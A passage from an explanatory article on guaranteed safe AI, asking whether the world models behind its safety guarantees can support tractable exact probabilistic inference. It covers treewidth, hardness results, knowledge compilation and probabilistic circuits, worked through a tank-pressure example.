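# Can provably safe AI rely on world models in which exact inference is tractable?

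## What a safety guarantee asks of a world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour, typically an upper limit on the probability that it causes harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the family its name and a shared definition. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where developers must show in numbers how rarely a system will fail and state the assumptions they made.

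A safety guarantee is a statement about a mathematical model of the world, and someone has to compute it. Calculating probabilities from a model, called probabilistic inference, is fast in some models and impractically slow in others, and it tends to be slow in models rich enough to describe a power grid or a hospital. Exact inference stays fast in certain families of models. Whether a safety guarantee can rely on those families depends on what they can describe, and on how much of the guarantee still holds if the calculation is only approximate.

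### The three components

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Conditions may change, for example if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars. Testers can also miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

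Their alternative has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The AI system itself can remain a black box, since the argument for safety relies on these three components.

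In the formal version, a world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty for which no single probability is known. For example, nobody has an accurate and readable model of a person, so the world model may include a range of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. A specification ψ takes the AI system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. If that number is the worst-case probability of harm under the model, the verifier must find an upper bound on ψ(π, *m*).

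The less formal Definition 3.1 has three conditions. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, and should err on the side of overstating them where that is feasible. The verifier, finally, must supply a quantitative guarantee, for which Dalrymple and colleagues accept several forms:

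- a proof that the system always meets the specification, relative to the model;
- a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning a number proved to be no smaller than the model's true probability;
- an asymptotic guarantee, under which an estimate of the bound converges to the right value as computing time grows.

They leave the list open by adding "other comparable assurance".

### Levels of world model and levels of verifier

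Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how far they should be trusted. At level 0 there is no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2 a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people can test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

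This scale measures how much safety a model would offer if somebody managed to build and use it, not how much computation it would need. A causal model that experts have audited line by line is at level 3 even if calculating a single probability from it would take longer than the age of the universe. A verifier may therefore be able only to estimate probabilities from a model that scores well. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" at level 4, and they note in a footnote that a more abstract model may make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate. They also suggest verifying the system for a short period at a time, which leaves less to calculate.

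The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad-hoc testing |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen contents |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: an automated tool adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also looks at the system's internal states |
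| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same eventual coverage, combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

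Dalrymple and colleagues write that for strong guarantees "we need a verifier at Level 8, 9, or 10." Level 10 is helpful but not strictly necessary when the guarantee is a formal proof. A program of a few hundred lines can check such a proof, so people need to understand only the checker.

The definition is looser than that sentence. An asymptotic guarantee satisfies Definition 3.1, and on the verifier scale it belongs at level 6 or 7. The formal version is looser still. Its verifier "computes or estimates" the value of ψ(π, *m*), and may be an algorithm that never terminates and keeps producing better estimates. The formal definition does not require the estimate available at a given time to be above the true probability, so a system can count as guaranteed safe while the only available estimate of its risk is too low. The step from level 7 to level 8 matters more for world models than any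 other on the scale, because it replaces a guarantee about the limit with one about the calculation actually run.

In 2024, the main worry about the upper levels was the labour they would require. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and they hoped that AI would take over much of it. This has begun to happen. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs in the process. These proofs concern what a program does, whereas a bound on the probability of harm in a factory or a hospital also involves a calculation over everything that might happen there. Making proofs easier to write does not by itself shorten that calculation.

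### Who pursues the idea

The 2024 paper brought together several research agendas that had developed separately. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who wants AI systems to learn a probability distribution over theories of the world; Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who propose hardware and software that carry proofs of compliance down to the physical level; and Sanjit Seshia, who works on the formal verification of systems with learned components, such as self-driving cars. The first author, David Dalrymple, was then setting up what became the largest public effort of this kind, the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder.

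That programme has since changed course. It began in mid-2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks outputs before they take effect. One strand would have spent £18 million on the machine learning this required. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped that strand because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the capabilities would soon arrive anyway. The money went to mathematical tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority.

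As of late 2026 the programme has £59 million and a new director, Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. A further call, on the programme's funding page, invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team attacks the results. This is mostly level 9 work on the verifier scale, of the kind that shows a failure is impossible under stated assumptions, so there is little need to calculate a probability.

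Probability remains central to the programme's theory strand. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, describes a common foundation for modelling languages that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, with state spaces that need not be finite or discrete. Her example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. She also wants the models to have enough structure for efficient reasoning. It isn't obvious that one language can be this expressive and still allow efficient reasoning, because making a language more expressive admits models in which inference is harder. Ammann accepts that finding a direct proof may not be tractable for some systems. For those, she hopes to use certificates, which are pieces of data that let a simple program check a claimed bound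 without repeating the search for it.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects under *Safeguarded AI*. Pawel Sobocinski leads one in Tallinn on a probabilistic logic built from diagrams, and Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard lead one at Kent on a type system for analysing probabilistic programs. Some of the projects have ended. Those still marked active on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include Radu Calinescu's framework at York for modelling and verifying stochastic systems, and Sam Staton's work at Oxford on the mathematics of probability.

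Staton's field is probabilistic programming, in which a statistical model is a computer program that makes random choices. In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, he calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" for writing world models, since a world model should be interpretable and able to include both physics and psychology. He shows a fragment of a program for an autonomous vehicle. The program draws a distance threshold at random between 4 and 7. If a pedestrian is closer than the threshold, the car brakes with a strength drawn from a bell curve around 0.8. Otherwise it keeps the throttle at 0.5. Much of the appeal is that an engineer can read this program and object to it.

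However, a program is much easier to read than to compute with. Another of Staton's examples estimates how likely a candidate is to win after leading a poll of 100 voters by 51 to 49. His program draws the true vote share uniformly between 0 and 1 and then draws 100 votes. The crudest method is to run the program millions of times, throw away the runs that don't reproduce the poll, and calculate how often the candidate wins in the rest. This gives an estimate of 0.58, whose accuracy depends on how many runs are kept. Even if a run only has to match the total of 51, about 99 in every 100 are thrown away, because all 101 possible totals are equally likely under this model.

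### The verifier's task as a query

A query is a question put to a probabilistic model. The verifier's basic query is P(harm | observation, action), the probability of harm given what the AI system has observed and what it proposes to do. The action is treated slightly differently from the observation because the system sets it. In a causal model, setting a variable affects the variables downstream of it but gives no evidence about those upstream. Once the model represents the action as set by the system, the query is an ordinary conditional probability.

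Suppose, as a running example, that an AI system controls the pressure in a tank and proposes to keep the plant running. The pressure sensor is faulty with probability 0.01, a relief valve is stuck with probability 0.02, and the operator, who must open the valve by hand, is absent with probability 0.1. These three events are independent. Harm occurs if the sensor is faulty and either the valve is stuck or the operator is absent. An alarm rings with probability 0.9 if the sensor is faulty and 0.05 if it is not. Safety engineers would draw the conditions for harm as a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. Dalrymple and colleagues point to fault trees as an established way to get quantitative bounds.

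The direct method is enumeration: list every case, work out its probability by multiplication, and add up the cases that matter.

| Sensor | Valve | Operator | Probability | Probability with alarm ringing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | stuck | absent | 0.00002 | 0.000018 | yes |
| faulty | stuck | present | 0.00018 | 0.000162 | yes |
| faulty | free | absent | 0.00098 | 0.000882 | yes |
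| faulty | free | present | 0.00882 | 0.007938 | no |
| working | stuck | absent | 0.00198 | 0.000099 | no |
| working | stuck | present | 0.01782 | 0.000891 | no |
| working | free | absent | 0.09702 | 0.004851 | no |
| working | free | present | 0.87318 | 0.043659 | no |

The three harmful rows add up to P(harm) = 0.00118. This is a marginal probability, the probability of an event with all other variables summed out. If the alarm rings, only the alarm column matters. Its harmful rows add up to 0.001062 and the whole column to 0.0585, so P(harm | alarm) = 0.001062 / 0.0585, or about 0.018. This is a conditional probability, the probability of an event after some variables have been observed, and it is about 15 times the marginal probability. If the specification allows a risk of at most 0.01, the plant may run until the alarm rings and then has to stop.

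A third type of query returns the most probable explanation, which is the single most likely assignment of values to all the unobserved variables. When the alarm is ringing, this is the last row of the table, where the sensor is working, the valve is free and the operator is present. That row accounts for about 75% of the remaining probability, and no harm occurs in it. The answer is correct but nearly useless for safety, because the risk lies in the less likely rows.

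All of this was exact inference, which computes the answer to a query as the model defines it, without approximation. That answer can still be wrong if the world model is wrong, for example if 0.01 was not the right figure for the sensor. An approximate method adds its own error, which can be measured in two ways. Additive error is the difference from the true probability, and relative error is that difference as a fraction of the true probability. If a method puts P(harm) at 0.002, its additive error is only 0.00082, but its relative error is about 70%. For a disaster with a true probability of one in a billion, a method that always answers zero has an additive error of one in a billion and a relative error of 100%.

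The choice between additive and relative error matters even more for conditional probabilities, because they are ratios. Suppose a method computes both 0.001062 and 0.0585 to within an additive error of 0.001. The quotient could then be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.036, so the verifier cannot determine whether the risk exceeds the limit of 0.01. With a relative error of 10% in each number, the quotient lies between about 0.015 and 0.022, so the verifier can confirm that the risk exceeds the limit. Rare harms and rare observations both require a bound on the relative error, which usually takes more computation to obtain.

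Enumeration was easy here because three yes-or-no variables have only eight combinations, or sixteen with the alarm. Each further variable doubles the number. A model with 100 such variables, which would be a modest description of a real plant, has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that processed a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years.

A large number of cases does not necessarily make exact inference impractical, though. In the tank example, independence gives P(harm) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.9) without the table, and a plant with 100 independent components might allow a similar shortcut. The question is whether a shortcut exists for a whole class of models. Computer scientists call a query tractable for a class if some algorithm answers it in time polynomial in the size of the model's representation, so that the time grows like the square or the cube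 of that size, for instance, and not exponentially. Inference on a full table meets this definition, because adding up the rows takes time proportional to the table's size. But the table doubles in size with each new variable, so a world model has to be compact as well as tractable.

Two classes of problem are commonly used to describe hardness. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution is quick to check, such as whether any combination of failures leads to harm. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many combinations lead to harm. For the tank, the answers are "yes" and "three". A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, and #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for either task. Computing a probability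 involves counting. If the sensor, the valve and the operator each failed independently with probability one half, P(harm) would be three eighths, because three of the eight equally likely combinations lead to harm.

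## Why exact probabilistic inference is hard in general

A Bayesian network describes the same probabilities as a full table, but more compactly, by recording only the direct dependencies between variables. It is a diagram with one node per variable and arrows that never lead back to where they started. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

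In the tank's network, one arrow runs from the sensor to the alarm, and one runs to harm from each of the sensor, the valve and the operator. The probability of a complete case is the product of one entry from each variable's table. If the sensor is faulty, the valve stuck, the operator absent and the alarm ringing, harm is certain, so the product is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.000018, as in the full table. The five small tables hold 13 numbers in total, while the full table has 32 entries, one for each combination of the variables. This difference grows quickly as variables are added. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs at most 800 numbers, while a full table needs about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

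A team of experts could realistically check 800 numbers, but computing with them is hard. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) describes models of this kind as easy to represent but "hard to run".

### From a formula to a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The idea is to translate a logical puzzle into a network, so that anyone who can compute probabilities in the network can also solve the puzzle. Take the formula

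(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Each bracket is a clause. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for x, y and z makes all three clauses true. The translation takes three steps:

1. Give x, y and z a node each, with no parents and a probability of one half of being true.
2. Give each clause a node whose parents are the variables in it. Its table contains only ones and zeros, so that the node is true exactly when the clause holds.
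3. Add a node A that is true exactly when the first two clause nodes are true, and a node B that is true exactly when A and the third clause node are true.

The query is P(B = true). Each of the eight choices for x, y and z has probability 1/8 and fixes the value of every other node. Two of them make all the clauses true, one where only y is true and one where x and z are true and y is false. So P(B = true) is 2/8. If the formula had no solution, this probability would be zero.

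The clauses are combined in stages, with two inputs to each "and" node, because a single node with every clause as a parent would need a table that doubles in size with each added clause. A formula with a thousand clauses needs 999 of these "and" nodes, each with a four-row table. The translation is therefore fast, so a polynomial-time algorithm for exact inference in every network would also decide in polynomial time whether any formula is satisfiable. Deciding this only requires knowing whether the probability is zero. An approximate method with a small relative error would also be enough, since it has to return zero when the true probability is zero.

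The exact probability also gives the number of solutions, since multiplying 2/8 by the eight possible choices gives two. Roth (1996) used this link between belief networks and counting in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*. Exact inference is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula and, up to a simple rescaling, no harder.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Polynomial-time algorithms find solutions to formulas with two variables per clause, like the one above, but counting their solutions is #P-complete. Roth showed that counting is also intractable for monotone formulas, which don't contain "not" and can always be satisfied by making every variable true. Fault trees are usually monotone, since a further component failure rarely makes a plant safer. To find out whether harm is possible in a monotone fault tree, one only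 has to check the case where every component fails, but computing the probability of harm can be as hard as any counting problem.

Deciding whether P(harm) exceeds a limit, which might be all a verifier needs, is in general no easier than computing P(harm) exactly. In a network built from a formula with *n* variables, P(harm) is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A binary search that tests about *n* different limits would therefore find the exact number of solutions.

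### Where the tables grow

The standard way to avoid enumeration is variable elimination, which sums out one variable at a time. Suppose a pump is working in hour 1, a working pump breaks within an hour with probability 0.01, and a crew repairs a broken one within an hour with probability 0.5. Using enumeration to find the probability that the pump is broken in hour 100 would require adding up the probabilities of 2⁹⁸ possible histories of the hours in between.

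Variable elimination works through the chain one hour at a time. In hour 2 the pump is broken with probability 0.01. In hour 3 the probability is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149, and the hour 2 probabilities are no longer needed. By hour 100 the probability has settled at about 0.0196. Each step needs four multiplications and leaves a table with two entries, so the calculation takes fewer than 400 multiplications.

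To eliminate a variable in a general network, the algorithm multiplies together all the tables that include it and sums the product over its values. This leaves a new table over all the other variables in those tables. The order of elimination doesn't affect the answer, but it can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose 50 machines depend on one power supply, and each of these variables has two possible values. Eliminating the supply first leaves a table over all 50 machines, with about 10¹⁵ entries. Eliminating the machines first never leaves a table with more than two entries.

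In some networks, every order of summing out the variables produces a large table. One example is a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns in which each cell has two possible states and depends on the cell above it and the cell to its left. Summing out the top left cell leaves a table over the cells to its right and below it. Summing out each later cell in the top row adds another cell from the second row to the table. After the whole top row is summed out, the table covers the second row and has 2ⁿ entries. For a 10 by 10 grid that is 1,024 entries, which a computer handles easily. For a 100 by 100 grid it is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A chain with the same 10,000 variables never needs a table with more than two entries after summing.

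Treewidth measures this difference. Its calculation starts from a graph that ignores the directions of the arrows and adds a link between any two parents of the same variable, because they appear in the same table. The variables are then eliminated one by one, and eliminating a variable links all its remaining neighbours to each other. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order. It is 1 for a chain or any other tree, 2 for a ring and *n* for an *n* by *n* grid. For the tank it is 3, because the table for harm already involves four variables.

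For yes-or-no variables, the time for exact inference is roughly the number of variables times 2 to the power of (treewidth + 1). At treewidth 30, the largest table has about two billion entries, which a good computer can still hold in memory, but at treewidth 60 it has about two billion billion. If the treewidth stays below a fixed number, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

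*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) reports that engineers commonly try to keep treewidth low by giving each variable few parents. This isn't enough, since the grid has high treewidth even though none of its cells has more than two parents.

### Whether low treewidth is necessary

Kwisthout and colleagues showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, any inference algorithm that works on arbitrary networks, not just variable elimination, takes time that grows almost exponentially with treewidth. Dániel Marx had already proved this, under the same hypothesis, for constraint problems, in which one has to choose values for variables so that certain pairs are compatible. Kwisthout and colleagues translated these problems into networks much as above, but arranged the "and" nodes so that the treewidth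 rose by at most three, which allowed Marx's result to carry over to inference.

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with up to three variables per clause is satisfiable. The hypothesis is that any algorithm needs at least *c*ⁿ steps for *n* variables in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than 1. In October 2026 this turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, which was formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which makes it directly relevant to inference. OpenAI published its own refutation at about the same time.

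The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues still holds as a conditional statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer supports any lower bound. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the same is true of every theorem that derives a lower bound from ETH. This has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory.

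An older result survives in part. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, studied undirected relatives of Bayesian networks with yes-or-no variables. They asked whether some special family of graphs might allow fast inference despite high treewidth, whatever numbers the tables contain. Their answer was no, and the argument runs as follows:

- Some NP-hard problems remain NP-hard on planar graphs, which one can draw on paper without crossing lines.
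- A large enough grid can imitate any planar graph. A table full of ones switches off a link, and a table that forces two variables to be equal merges them into one.
- Any graph with high enough treewidth can imitate a large grid in the same way.

So an algorithm that was fast on even one family of graphs with growing treewidth could solve NP-hard problems quickly. The last step relied on a conjecture about how much treewidth is enough, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. The argument also assumes a somewhat stronger form of P ≠ NP, which rules out even a different fast program for each input size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues derived sharper bounds from the exponential time hypothesis, but those bounds are no longer supported. The remaining result is that worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022),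 in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, also concluded from a different conjecture that deterministic inference needs memory exponential in treewidth.

All of these results are conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, and it would include satisfiability if it equalled NP. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that the new algorithms leave the question open because they still take more than polynomial time. It was still open in November, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and mathematics. According to the article, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June that there was no viable line of attack. He suggested first trying to prove that satisfiability has no quadratic-time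 algorithm, and predicted that this would fail too.

Exact inference is hard in general if some counting problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, an assumption that *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) writes as FP ≠ #P. This assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP, because it follows from P ≠ NP but might be true even if P equalled NP. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would therefore not necessarily make exact inference fast.

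### High treewidth with well-behaved tables

The argument about imitating grids works only if we can choose the table entries freely, but real tables often follow a simple rule. Suppose that harm occurs if any one of 100 independent components fails. The table for harm has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and the treewidth is 100 because computing it involves linking all 100 parents of harm to one another. Yet the probability of no harm is the product of the components' probabilities of not failing. If harm instead requires at least three failures, an algorithm can compute its probability by going through the components one by one and tracking only the number of failures so far.

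Exact inference can take polynomial time even on a planar grid, however large the treewidth is. This holds when each table depends only on whether two neighbouring cells agree, and no individual cell is biased towards a particular value. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite 1966 work by the physicist Michael Fisher on models of magnetism for this result.

Inference can be hard even when every table is simple. The tables in the formula network contained only coin flips, "or" and "and", and "or" alone is enough. Take a monotone formula made of clauses, and build a network with a fair coin for each of its *n* variables and an "or" node for each clause. The probability that all the "or" nodes are true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, and Roth showed that counting those solutions is intractable. The difficulty depends on whether the tables still have a short description after the algorithm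 multiplies them together. With 100 components and one "or" node, the algorithm needs only one bit, which records whether any component has failed so far. With many overlapping "or" nodes, there may be no such summary. Some programs search for this kind of structure and store the result as a circuit, which Broadrick and colleagues note can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent graphical model.

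### What hardness means for one world model

NP-hardness and #P-hardness are properties of a whole class of models. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can perform exact inference in every Bayesian network, but inference may still be tractable in the network for a particular chemical plant. Engineers can choose the variables, divide the plant into weakly connected parts and use rules that are easy to summarise. They can also work out in advance how much time and memory variable elimination will need, because the elimination order determines the size of every table. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, but any order that keeps the tables small enough is sufficient.

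Sometimes a few variables cause most of the difficulty. If every unit in a plant depends on the weather, the mains voltage and the shift on duty, fixing those three may leave a set of separate trees. If each of the three has two possible values, the verifier can do eight easy calculations and take their weighted sum. Complexity theorists study the same idea in formulas and call such a set of variables a strong backdoor. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds a backdoor of at most *k* variables leaving a tree-like formula, or establishes that none exists. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula but doubly exponential in *k*, so it suits only very small backdoors. Improving much on that running time would require a faster algorithm for 3-SAT than any known in October 2026.

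Worst-case hardness does limit general modelling languages. If a language can express every network with small tables, no polynomial-time method can answer every query about every model written in it, unless hard counting problems can also be solved in polynomial time. This applies to the common language that ARIA's programme aims to develop. If AI systems write the world models, developers would have to restrict the systems to a tractable class of models, or check how much computation inference needs in each model before relying on it. Deleting an arrow that slows inference would speed up the calculation, but if the dependence exists in the real plant, the bound may no longer hold for that plant.

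A grid can arise naturally from modelling a system over time. Suppose 40 components stand in a line, and each one's state depends on its own state and its left-hand neighbour's state an hour earlier. Over many hours, this is essentially a grid, with components along one side and time along the other. Even if the components start out independent, summing out the past hour by hour soon produces a table over all 40, with about a trillion entries. If the verifier only has to cover five hours, it can instead go through the line component by component, using tables over only about five variables at a time. Verifying a system for a short period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, can therefore reduce the computation exponentially, as long as the dependencies between components are no more complex than in this example.

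## Circuits that answer probabilistic queries exactly

A verifier that checks every action of an AI system queries the same world model many times. Ten checks a second add up to about 315 million a year. Days of computation in advance can be worthwhile if each query then takes a few milliseconds. Computer scientists call this approach knowledge compilation. A compiler translates the model once, offline, into a form in which queries are fast.

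If exact inference in a model is hard, compiling the model may take too long or produce a circuit too large to store. But engineers find this out before the AI system starts work. If compilation succeeds, they also know how long each query will take, because the time depends only on the size of the circuit.

### Four compiled forms

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen compiled forms for logical formulas by how compact they are and which queries and changes they support in polynomial time. It advises designers to list the queries and changes an application needs, then choose the most compact form that supports them all.

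The forms in their map are circuits that combine variables and negated variables using "and" and "or" gates. Without further restrictions, such a circuit is no easier to query than an ordinary formula. The four forms most relevant here each restrict the gates differently, and the last was introduced after the map.

**Decomposable negation normal form (DNNF)** requires every "and" gate to be decomposable, which means that no two of its inputs share a variable. The tank's condition for harm, faulty AND (stuck OR absent), meets this requirement. To find out whether harm is possible, a program works from the inputs towards the output. An "or" gate can be true if any of its inputs can, and an "and" gate can be true if all of its inputs can. The second rule would fail without decomposability, because in "x and not x" each input can be true separately but both can't be true together. Of the restrictions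 Darwiche and Marquis applied to the gates of a general circuit, only decomposability made any of their queries tractable by itself.

**Deterministic DNNF (d-DNNF)** adds the requirement that at most one input of each "or" gate is true in any given case. The tank's formula breaks this rule, since the valve can be stuck while the operator is absent. An equivalent formula obeys it:

faulty AND (stuck OR (not stuck AND absent))

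We can now compute the probability of harm by replacing each variable with its probability, "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. This gives 0.01 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.00118, as in the full table. The same replacement in the original formula gives 0.01 × (0.02 + 0.1) = 0.0012, which is slightly too high because it counts the overlap twice. Counting overlaps twice never makes the result too low, so if the variables are independent, a decomposable circuit that isn't deterministic still gives a sound upper bound, though the bound may be useless if there are many overlaps.

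**Ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs)** are flow charts that test one variable at a time, always in the same order. If harm requires at least three failures among 100 components, the chart only needs to track the number of failures so far, so fewer than 300 boxes cover all 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Two charts that use the same order are easy to combine with "and" or "or", and easy to check for whether one implies the other. If one chart describes a design and the other describes what the design is allowed to do, checking that the first implies the second verifies the design.

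**Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs)**, which Adnan Darwiche introduced in 2011, generalize OBDDs. They replace the fixed variable order with a vtree, a tree that splits the variables into two groups and then keeps splitting each group in two. An SDD can branch on a whole formula about one group, rather than only on a single variable as an OBDD does. If the first group contains the valve and the operator, the tank's SDD has two branches. In one, the valve is stuck or the operator is absent, and harm occurs if the sensor is faulty. In the other, the valve is free and the operator is present, and harm never occurs. The branches can't both apply, so the diagram is deterministic. An OBDD is the special case in which every split separates one variable from the rest.

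| Form | Restriction | Questions with fast answers |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | Decomposable | Is harm possible, given these observations? Which cases lead to it? |
| d-DNNF | Decomposable and deterministic | How many cases lead to harm? How probable is it? Is it certain? |
| OBDD | Also tests single variables in a fixed order | Are two diagrams equivalent? If they share an order, does one imply the other? |
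| SDD | Also splits the variables according to a vtree | The same questions as for OBDDs, if the two diagrams share a vtree |

Each step from DNNF to d-DNNF to OBDD makes some formulas take up far more space. A verifier that only needs the probability of harm should therefore use d-DNNF, because the fixed variable order of an OBDD can require a much larger circuit.

### Weighted model counting

The arithmetic above is an example of weighted model counting, which gives each variable one weight for being true and another for being false. The weight of a case is the product of its variables' weights, and the weighted count of a formula is the total weight of the cases that make it true. If every weight is 1, the weighted count is the number of those cases, which is 3 for the tank. If the weights are the probabilities of independent variables, the weighted count for the tank is P(harm).

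Most variables in a world model depend on each other, but adding extra variables lets us put all the randomness in independent variables and express the rest as logic. For example, the tank's alarm rings with probability 0.9 if the sensor is faulty and 0.05 if it works. We can represent this with two independent biased coins that land heads with these probabilities. The alarm rings if the sensor is faulty and the first coin lands heads, or if the sensor works and the second coin lands heads. A network of yes-or-no variables needs at most one coin for each number in its probability tables.

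The compiler then has to make the formula decomposable and deterministic, which it can do by considering cases, as Darwiche and Marquis describe. Suppose two parts of a formula share the variable x, so the "and" gate joining them isn't decomposable. The compiler makes one copy of both parts with x set to true and one with x set to false, and joins the copies with an "or" gate. The parts no longer share x, and only one copy can apply at a time. Considering the valve's two states this way turns "stuck or absent" into "stuck or (not stuck and absent)".

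Each variable handled this way could double the size of the circuit. In practice, the copies become simpler, many split into unrelated parts, and the compiler stores identical parts only once. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023), which uses compiled circuits in training neural networks, notes that off-the-shelf compilers do this case analysis using satisfiability solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas.

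The circuit's structure comes from the logic, and the probabilities enter only as weights. If new maintenance records put the sensor's failure rate at 0.03, the verifier changes one number and gets 0.03 × 0.118 = 0.00354 without recompiling the circuit. Adding a second valve to the plant changes the logic, so the compiler has to run again.

People can't realistically review a compiled circuit. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish the languages people write models in from the languages programs compile them into, and observe that the most powerful compiled forms are unsuitable for people to read. Experts therefore have to audit the original model, so a compiler mistake could go undetected unless the compiler also produces a proof that its output is correct.

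### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit represents a probability distribution directly, without first translating it into logic. As Peharz defines it, it is a network with three types of node:

- An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, such as the state of a valve or a bell curve for a temperature.
- A product node multiplies its inputs.
- A sum node adds its inputs after multiplying each by a weight that isn't negative.

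Developers can compile such a circuit from a Bayesian network or train it on data, much as they train a neural network. The tank's full distribution, including the alarm, fits into two lines:

T = 0.01 · faulty · alarm₁ · R + 0.99 · working · alarm₂ · valve · operator · safe

R = 0.02 · stuck · operator · harm + 0.98 · free · (0.1 · absent · harm + 0.9 · present · safe)

The inputs "faulty", "working", "stuck", "free", "absent", "present", "harm" and "safe" each equal 1 if the word is true of the case and 0 if not. The input alarm₁ is 0.9 if the alarm rings and 0.1 if it is silent, and alarm₂ is 0.05 if it rings and 0.95 if it is silent. The input "valve" is 0.02 for a stuck valve and 0.98 for a free one, and "operator" is 0.1 for an absent operator and 0.9 for a present one. For any complete case, T equals that case's probability in the full table.

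Four properties determine which queries are easy, and this circuit has all of them:

- A circuit is smooth if the inputs of every sum concern the same variables. This is why the first term of R includes the operator, who makes no difference to harm if the valve is stuck.
- It is decomposable if the inputs of every product concern disjoint sets of variables.
- It is deterministic if at most one input of every sum is non-zero for any complete assignment. The sensor is either faulty or working, so only one term of T can be non-zero.
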